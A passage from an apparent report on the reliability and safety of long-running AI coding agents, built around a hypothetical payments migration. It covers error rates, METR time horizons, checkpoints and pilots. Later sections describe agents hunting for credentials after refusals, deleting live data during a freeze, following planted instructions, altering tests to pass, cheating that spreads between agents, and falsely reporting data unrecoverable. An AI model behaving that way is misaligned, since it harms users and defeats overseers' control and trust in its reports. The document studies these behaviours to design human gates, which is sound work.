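If the payments job were one unbroken chain of 4,000 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, it would almost certainly fail. But an error in one file need not affect the others. Each file takes ten steps, which all succeed about 90 per cent of the time, so roughly 362 of the 400 files would come out right, or 396 with the verifier. Even with the verifier, the chance that all 400 are right is below 2 per cent. Dropping the column therefore requires a check of the whole codebase, even if the results for single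 files look good.

### Why steps are not independent

The formula doesn't account for recovery. After a failed test, an agent can edit the file again, so the mistake adds only a few calls. Where feedback is good, $p^n$ is therefore too low. It can also be too high, because one error may cause others. An agent that misunderstands how the new library handles refunds will probably repeat the mistake in every file it converts.

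Sinha and colleagues found that errors also spread in a less obvious way. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model had the plan and all the facts it needed, so it could fail only in carrying out the plan. Five of the seven models in the main test got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step, about half its runs would have got through 69 turns.

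Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were, an effect they call self-conditioning. They think this probably happens because a model produces a plausible continuation of its context, and wrong answers plausibly follow earlier wrong answers. Models of more than 200 billion parameters also became less accurate when the history contained errors. The length of the text did not cause this, because the same models were still almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history.

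Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most agents now use reasoning models, so the effect may matter less than it did in 2025. But reasoning doesn't entirely remove the influence of an agent's history. In Ye's test, deepseek-v4-pro kept calling broken tools even after noting in its reasoning that they had failed.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models without reasoning failed beyond six. Newer models have replaced these. Adding numbers is also far simpler than rewriting code, where an agent has many possible actions but can usually test and undo them.

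### A million steps without an error

If a model's own history makes it less accurate, a builder can give each step to an agent that has no history. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves, and their system, MAKER, completed it without a mistake.

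MAKER treats every move as a separate task. It collects answers for that move until one answer is ahead of the others by $k$ votes, and discards any response that shows signs of being unreliable. The effect of the voting is easy to calculate. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and if in the worst case all the wrong votes agree, the right move wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

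The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with an assumed accuracy of 99 per cent per vote.

| Lead required ($k$) | Wrong moves | Chance of no error in the whole puzzle |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes slightly more than four votes per move on average, so the whole puzzle would need about 4.3 million answers. This calculation assumes the votes are independent. If the model gets a particular position wrong most of the time, voting makes the wrong move nearly certain.

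*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, reaches a similar principle. If a system splits a long task into small parts and cross-checks each one, errors can shrink almost to zero instead of building up. The analysis requires sound checks and does not cover debate between agents, whose messages may be persuasive but wrong. By this reasoning, the payments script's tests deserve more trust than its reviewers' opinions.

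Splitting also makes recording errors harder to catch, because an agent that sees only the current state can't tell whether an earlier agent recorded it wrongly. *LEAD* (2026), a study of recovery in long puzzles, uses this kind of isolation as a baseline and has models write out both the move and the resulting state, which makes it possible to distinguish a badly chosen move from a badly recorded one. In the payments job, marking an unconverted file as finished in the progress list would be a recording error, and every later step that relied on the list would go wrong.

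### Measuring tasks by human time

A software task has no fixed number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and has each model attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length $t$:

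$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which it succeeds with probability $p$ is

$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For example, if $h = 16$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$, the 80 per cent horizon is about 1.6 hours and the 90 per cent horizon is 25 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon therefore greatly overstates the length of task that a team could hand over without checking the result.

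With a constant error rate, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, or 5 hours in this example. The curve in the example is flatter, probably in part because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure rate therefore came from tasks it could not do at all.

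A time horizon also differs from the length of time an agent can work alone, because it is measured in human working time and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they can be done separately. By that standard, converting 400 files is one short task repeated 400 times, but finding a fault that appears only when all the converted files run together could be a long task.

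The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
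| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing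 The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### How far to trust a horizon

The choice of tasks affects the estimated horizon more than anything else. An analysis by METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. The shape of the curve also matters, and a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened it. When the same analysis counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

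Equal multiples of human time don't always mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth rate looks more dependable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

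A larger problem for planning real projects is that METR's tasks are more self-contained and clearly specified than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead gives figures for the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for checking training runs to about 25 per cent for complex code that runs models.

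Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with an estimate of what METR's method would give for the best models in September. The estimate for 80 per cent success was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the horizon from OpenAI's own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on a general index of capabilities, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the lower internal figures are consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. A horizon of a working week therefore doesn't show that an agent can plan and complete a week of the payments team's migration alone.

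### Making a run last longer

A builder can lengthen a run without changing the model, mostly by limiting how much work one error can spoil.

A checkpoint is a saved state to which the run can return. Suppose the run checks its work every $m$ steps and, after an error, goes back to the last good checkpoint. If the check finds every error, a job of $n$ steps takes on average

$$\frac{n}{p^m}$$

steps, including the repeated ones. At 99 per cent per step, a job of 1,000 steps takes about 1,106 steps with a checkpoint every ten. With only one check at the end, it would take 23 million.

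Checks also take time. If one check takes as long as four steps, the run is fastest with a check about every 18 steps, but the exact interval isn't critical. Checking and saving after every ten steps, which in the payments job means after every file, takes only about 6 per cent longer. An ordinary version-control commit is enough to save the files, but it can't restore a dropped database column.

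How much a checkpoint helps depends on how many errors its test catches. In a run of 100 steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time, a verifier that catches half the errors raises the chance of success from 37 to 61 per cent, while one that catches 99 per cent of them raises it to 99 per cent. Running a weak test suite twice usually won't make it a strong one, because it tends to miss the same errors each time. Even the thorough tests in the Bun port missed some mistakes. Asking the model to check its own work is a weak substitute for tests. Sinha and colleagues found that a prompt to verify each answer did not fully remove self-conditioning.

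Removing the earlier history worked better, reducing the effect in models that don't reason first. This result and the million-step puzzle both support using a fresh subagent for each unit of work. The benefit may be smaller with reasoning models, but Khullar and colleagues showed that a fresh context also helps with reviewing.

Progress notes serve a similar purpose for an agent that has to continue after compaction. They sit in a file outside the context window and record what is finished, what comes next and which rules apply. The evidence for them is indirect. Salle and colleagues showed that summaries often lose instructions. A file keeps the instructions word for word, but it helps only if the harness puts them back into the context. The harness should also write the record of finished files itself, from test results. *BABA-Bench* showed that agents often claim completion falsely, and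 a false entry would mislead every agent that read it.

Explicit completion criteria deal with agents that stop too soon. The most direct evidence is the small test in *When May an Agent Stop?*, where a controller that demanded proof prevented premature stops. For the payments job, a program could end the conversion stage only when all of these hold:

- A text search finds no remaining use of the old library.
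- The full set of tests passes.
- The number of tests that ran is at least as high as before the migration.

The last condition guards against skipped tests.

### Measuring one's own system

The payments team can't tell from published horizons how well its own agents will handle its own files. It needs a pilot that runs each task several times from the same starting state. A single run per task gives an average, but doesn't show whether the failures are random.

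Results from τ-bench, a simulated customer service test, show why this matters. In its airline version, an agent talks to a simulated passenger, looks up or changes bookings through tools, and must follow the airline's policy. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports agents' accuracy and the consistency of their outcomes across runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the agents.

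| Accuracy | Consistency of outcomes |
|---:|---:|
| 83.1% | 0.77 |
| 80.8% | 0.65 |
| 78.5% | 0.50 |
| 65.4% | 0.31 |
| 32.1% | 0.69 |

The first three agents differ by less than five points in accuracy, but the third is much less consistent than the first. The last agent is more consistent than the second, probably because it keeps failing the same tasks. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

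The results also depend on correct grading. The Princeton version keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because the others had faults such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions or requests that the airline's policy forbade. Before a team blames an agent for failing a task, someone should check by hand that the expected answer is right.

A common measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the chance that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. If a task succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate is

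$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. Imagine two agents that each succeed 75 per cent of the time. One always converts three files out of four and always fails on the fourth. The other has a 75 per cent chance on every file. Over four runs, pass^4 is 75 per cent for the first agent and 32 per cent for the second, and they need different remedies. Retrying never helps the first agent, so its difficult files should go to a different model or an engineer. With a reliable test and up to four attempts per file, the second would convert more than 99 per cent of them.

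High reliability takes many runs to establish. After thirty runs without a failure, the upper limit on the true failure rate is almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The team would need about 300 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1 per cent. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing 99 per cent horizons, which would require many more tasks.

The pilot should also report success by task length, because an overall average hides where the failures are. The figures below are invented.

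| File size | Files in the job | Success in the pilot | Expected failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 250 | 98% | 5 |
| Medium | 120 | 93% | 8 |
| Large | 30 | 70% | 9 |

The large files make up less than a tenth of the job but about 40 per cent of the expected failures. A random sample of 20 files would probably contain only one or two of them, so the team should sample a fixed number from each group. If the pilot confirms the pattern, engineers can split the large files or convert them by hand. The team should keep the pilot files and repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the tools.

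## How long runs cause harm, and the signs to look for

A pilot counts a converted file as a success if its tests pass, regardless of what else the agent did. Suppose an editor in the payments job can't run the refund tests because the test database rejects its connection. It searches the configuration files, finds a password for the live database and runs the tests there. The tests pass and the file is correct. Unlike an agent that stops early or loses the goal, this editor has finished its work, but it has also put invented refunds among real customers' records.

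Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further than the user would approve, misunderstand what an action affects, obey instructions hidden in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. In practice, the last also includes trying to raise a test score at the expense of what the user wanted. Each cause tends to leave a different sign in the trace.

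### Going beyond what was asked

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking for permission, it searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. In another case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it set out to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

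Runs like these are hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. The sign to look for is an agent that has a call refused and then tries another way to do the same thing, such as using a new credential or an option that turns a check off. In the payments job, the run should stop if the agent gets a connection error and then searches for the word "password".

### Misjudging what an action affects

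A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program on a shared computing cluster. According to Anthropic, the agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent had understood the request, but the job could have been a colleague's.

The sign here is a destructive call in the trace with no earlier call that established who owned the target or whether it was a test copy. People reading a trace easily overlook a missing step, so it is better to have a program check for one. For instance, before the agent drops the column, the trace should contain a query that identifies the database and a search for code that still reads the column.

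The trace doesn't always show which cause was at work. Anthropic's log includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, but an agent that had confused two databases would have sent the same commands.

### Following instructions planted in what the agent reads

Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send the project's settings file to a web address "for validation". Settings files often contain passwords. The instruction could also be in a code comment, a web page or the build settings of a third-party library, and the payments editors will probably read all of these while they learn the new library.

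One warning sign is an address or command that first appears in a tool result and later appears in one of the agent's own calls, although the task gives no reason to use it. A program can find such cases by tracing every outgoing address back to its first appearance. A harmless documentation link would also match, so a match is only a reason to look more closely. The search needs the full trace, not the compacted context.

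### Pursuing a score or goal the user did not intend

The refund test in the payments job expected 12.50 and got 1250. An agent can make the test pass by correcting the conversion or by changing the expected value to 1250. Either way, the harness receives "12 passed". Changing the expected value is an example of reward hacking, which means satisfying a check while defeating its purpose.

In the best-known case, from July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The messages were a warning sign because the assignment didn't call for any. In ordinary coding work, the signs are changes to test files, a falling number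 of tests, and code that returns a test's expected answer as a fixed value.

A reviewer should start with the agent's tool calls and the files it changed, because its own explanations are unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Both can be true, because an agent can knowingly break a limit and hide the breach to finish the user's own task.

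Nobody has good figures on how common each cause is. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints from users. A model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43 per cent as overeagerness, 17 per cent as destructive actions and 6 per cent as reward hacking, and rated 121 complaints as severe. The complaints are unverified, and they probably understate reward hacking, because users can report only what they notice and a successful cheat looks like finished work.

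### SABER: ordinary requests in hazardous workspaces

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents avoid a hazard, which can't be learned from complaints. It tested 13 models on 716 small software projects, each built with a hazard in it. Each project ran in an isolated container with source code, settings and usually some history. The model received a request and worked through a shell, and sometimes other tools, until it stopped or reached a step limit. The runs were automatic, with nobody to approve actions.

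The hazards were of three kinds. The table gives the share of runs with a harmful violation.

| Hazard | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | All 13 models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions planted in files or tool results | 289 | 43.7% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| A risky shortcut beside a safe route, with no attacker | 186 | 60.2% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| A warning somewhere in the project | 241 | 63.1% | 66.5% | 82.5% |

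Opus 4.6 did best overall, with violations in 54.7 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 84.7 per cent. The models did almost as much harm without an attacker as with one, so guarding only against planted instructions leaves much of the risk in place. Warnings in the project helped little. In a typical example, a request to reset a database would be routine in development, but the project's files show that the database is live.

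In 9 per cent of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the risk only after the harm had happened, so an agent's own decision to stop can't replace a human gate.

The headline figure reflects what the agent did during each run as well as the final state of the project. Rules searched each run's commands, tool calls and state changes for harmful patterns, and a model acting as judge could add violations but not remove them. Recommending an unsafe action could also count as a violation. The percentages exclude runs in which the model failed or refused when a safe route existed. Across all its runs, Opus 4.6 caused a violation in about 47 per cent, finished safely in 31 per cent, refused with good reason in 8 per cent, and failed or refused needlessly in the remaining 14 or 15 per cent.

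More importantly, every task in SABER contained a trap, so the results describe what these models do when they meet a hazard. Most of the 400 payment files contain no hazard. Some violations, such as overly loose file permissions, are also easy to reverse. The containers lacked the access controls of a real company, and newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in the test. The choice of agent loop made little difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, SABER reports average violation rates of 70.5, 67.8 and 68.0 per cent with three different loops.

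### How often agents cheat

Newer models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are nine of the 20 models:

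| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

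Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A buyer could equally say the agent misjudged what the deletion would affect.

AISI also measured cheating, using tasks in which models had to find hidden text in simulated computer systems by a permitted route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The tasks and models differ too much to compare these rates directly with Gray Swan's. Both sets of figures also depend on recognising cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns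 that human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable at this, and so plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect.

Low rates still matter in a large run. If each of the 400 editors had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, independently of the others, the chance of at least one cheat would be

$$1 - 0.992^{400} \approx 96\%$$

Most files are less tempting than Gray Swan's scenarios, so the real chance should be lower. But the formula also assumes that agents don't influence each other.

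### How cheating spreads from one agent to others

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested that assumption in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

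When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the tests had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The size of the effect depended on the model. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna in one experiment, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

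Cheating spread even when cheats were rejected. A reviewing model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", went on to cheat themselves. The record apparently showed them how to cheat as well as giving them permission. Permission also had an effect by itself. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. The payments team should keep that promise out of its prompts.

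Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that changed only a label, because cheating neighbours were not assigned at random after the first round. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

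Warnings worked best when they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without these warnings. In the smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

All the network results come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and a real codebase seldom has a test that only a cheat can pass. Still, the payments editors share a working copy, so one can open a file that another has just converted and find a hard-coded answer in it. A search for duplicated text may miss cheats that spread this way, because in one of Vaid's experiments every cheating agent wrote its own code. Several changed tests soon after the first are a better sign. Fresh subagents may limit the spread. Within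 one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 39 per cent when a new agent took over with only written notes and 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record.

### Two incidents and their missing approvals

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had read patient records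 or personal information, or deleted anything.

By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past runs. The team emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 29 days later. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

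Information Age's account doesn't mention anyone having to approve access to an outside system. If no approval was required, there should have been a gate between the failed attempt and the agent's next target. Human review came only weeks later, too late to prevent the breach, though it could still have led to a prompt warning.

The other incident involved a coding agent made by Replit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app when it deleted the app's live database. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing more without permission. The agent then said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and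 announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Lemkin had asked for approval only through an instruction to the model, and no gate stopped the database command from running without it. If he had believed the agent's false report and rebuilt the data by hand, the report could have added to the harm, so a person should check the backups directly after an incident.

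People have much more time to intervene in some of these cases than in others. A person can reject an altered test at the merge, hours after the agent changed it, but nobody can retrieve a password once it has left the company's network.

| Cause | Sign in the trace | Latest point at which a person could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond what was asked: the Medicare portal | A refused request, then an approach to another system for similar data | After the failed attempt, before the agent approached the portal |
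| Going beyond what was asked: the deleted live database | A command that changes data during a freeze | Before the database ran the command |
| Misjudging what an action affects: "cancel my job" | A delete call with no earlier check of the owner | Before the delete call ran, with the job's name and owner in view |
| Following planted instructions: the settings file | An outgoing address that first appeared in a file the agent read | Before the file left the network |
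| Pursuing a score: the altered refund test | A changed expected value, or fewer tests than before | At the merge, or before other agents saw the change if they share files |

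## Deciding where the human gates go

Each of these cases had a last moment when a person could have prevented the harm. The payments team has to pick such moments before the run starts, and it can't stop the run at every tool call. Many builders pick none. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows for the automation platform n8n, found a person between the model's output and the resulting action in only 2.78 per cent of them. Many of those actions are probably harmless, but gates seem to exist only where somebody has deliberately added them.

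### Five places to put a person

| Position | What a person can catch there | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the run | A wrong order of steps, a missing rule, permissions that are too broad | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and facts that emerge later |
| A single action | A wrong target or recipient that the request shows | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
| A fixed interval, such as every 50 files | A repeated mistake, before it reaches every file | An irreversible action between two checks |
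| The merge or release | Faults in the collected result, such as altered tests | Effects that have already left the working copy |
| Review afterwards | Patterns across many runs, and breaches that nobody noticed | Harm already done |

Review afterwards isn't a gate in the strict sense, because the run doesn't wait for it. It can still limit the damage.

Approving the plan takes little time and happens early enough that anything can still be changed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests letting the approver edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Editing works well when a script is missing one rule, which an engineer can add in a minute.

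A human gate on a single action can miss harm that was set up in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is the right one and the file name is ordinary. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier. The request to drop the payments column has the same problem.

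Human checks at fixed intervals are good for catching mistakes that repeat. If the agents misunderstand how the new library handles refunds, a reviewer who checks after every 50 files will find the error with 350 files still to go. But the timing of these checks doesn't depend on risk. An agent could send a password to an outside address just before the run reaches its fiftieth file, and the check would come too late.

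At the merge, the reviewer can see the whole change and compare the tests with their earlier versions, but a large change is hard to review. Splitting it into several smaller merges makes each review easier and leaves less to undo if one goes wrong.

Some systems add gates with no fixed place. Zhou and colleagues' survey of harnesses describes escalation triggers, which let an agent work alone until it meets a stated sign of risk, such as sensitive data. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the program that coordinates the agents can request a review when costs build up or behaviour looks unusual. These triggers are suited to signs of trouble that appear in a trace.

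### What makes an action worth a gate

Builders usually decide by four criteria:

- **Reversibility.** Restoring a file takes minutes, but nobody can recall a payment or an email with any confidence.
- **Extent of damage.** An error in a test database affects a few engineers, while the same command on the live one affects every customer.
- **New authority.** The agent asks for a credential, grants access to somebody or contacts a system it hasn't used before.
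- **Uncertainty.** The target is ambiguous, the agent is behaving unusually, or earlier attempts have failed.

IMDA's list is similar. It includes high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and adds limits that users set, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

It is hard to judge any of this from an action's technical form. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a click is about the simplest thing an agent can do on a computer, yet it may confirm a deletion. A long shell command may only count the lines in a file. Rules based on the type of tool are therefore easy to write but crude. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, lets the agent read files freely but by default asks before edits, shell commands and network requests. Approval for edits lasts for the session, and approval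 for a shell command can be permanent for a project. Such a gate may therefore become a standing permission after the first day, although CodeBuddy asks again if a permitted command looks suspicious.

Some evidence supports concentrating human gates on actions that change something. *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on τ-bench, the simulated customer service test. (The paper's system is unrelated to the benchmark of hazardous workspaces also called SABER.) Steps that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, made up 14 to 18 per cent of all steps, and the rest only gathered information.

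For each run, they counted how far the number of steps of each type differed from a correct solution. Each additional difference in steps that change something was associated with 55 to 96 per cent lower odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For information-gathering steps, the odds were 1 to 19 per cent lower. Part of this gap arises because τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so an extra cancellation always counts as a failure, while an extra search usually doesn't. The figures still describe many real jobs fairly well, because customers also care about which bookings exist at the end, not how many searches the agent made.

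Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, then had agents ask the user to confirm before each step that would change something, which was about one turn in six. They used a corrected version of τ-bench. With Qwen3-Thinking, confirmation raised success on airline tasks from 58.0 to 68.7 per cent, and adding a reminder of the rules before such steps raised it to 78.7. On retail tasks, confirmation raised success from 66.9 to 80.5 per cent, but adding the reminder lowered it slightly, to 77.7. These versions also removed clutter from the agent's context, so confirmation may not account for all of the gain. Stronger models gained less from the complete system. GPT-5 went from 78.9 to 82.0 per cent on airline tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on retail tasks with the system than without it.

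Another model played the user in all these tests. It had access to the customer's goals and never got tired or distracted, so the results show what confirmation could achieve with an unusually patient reviewer.

The rule is also too broad for the payments job, because even editing a file or saving a test report changes something. If one step in six needed confirmation, the 4,000 steps would still produce about 670 requests, nearly all for edits that the team can undo. The team also needs the other criteria to reduce the requests to a handful.

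### Spacing the checks when mistakes can be redone

For reversible work, a gate mainly saves time. An early check limits how much the agent has to repeat, but every check costs the user some attention. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned this trade-off into a scheduling problem. (This is a different group from the survey of harnesses.) They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or converting invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people handled errors in the same four stages:

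1. **Confirm.** The user looks at the current state and decides whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, the user goes through the steps one at a time to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent what to change.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The model assumes that a mistake makes every later state wrong, and that a successful check clears all the steps before it. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$. The expected remaining time is

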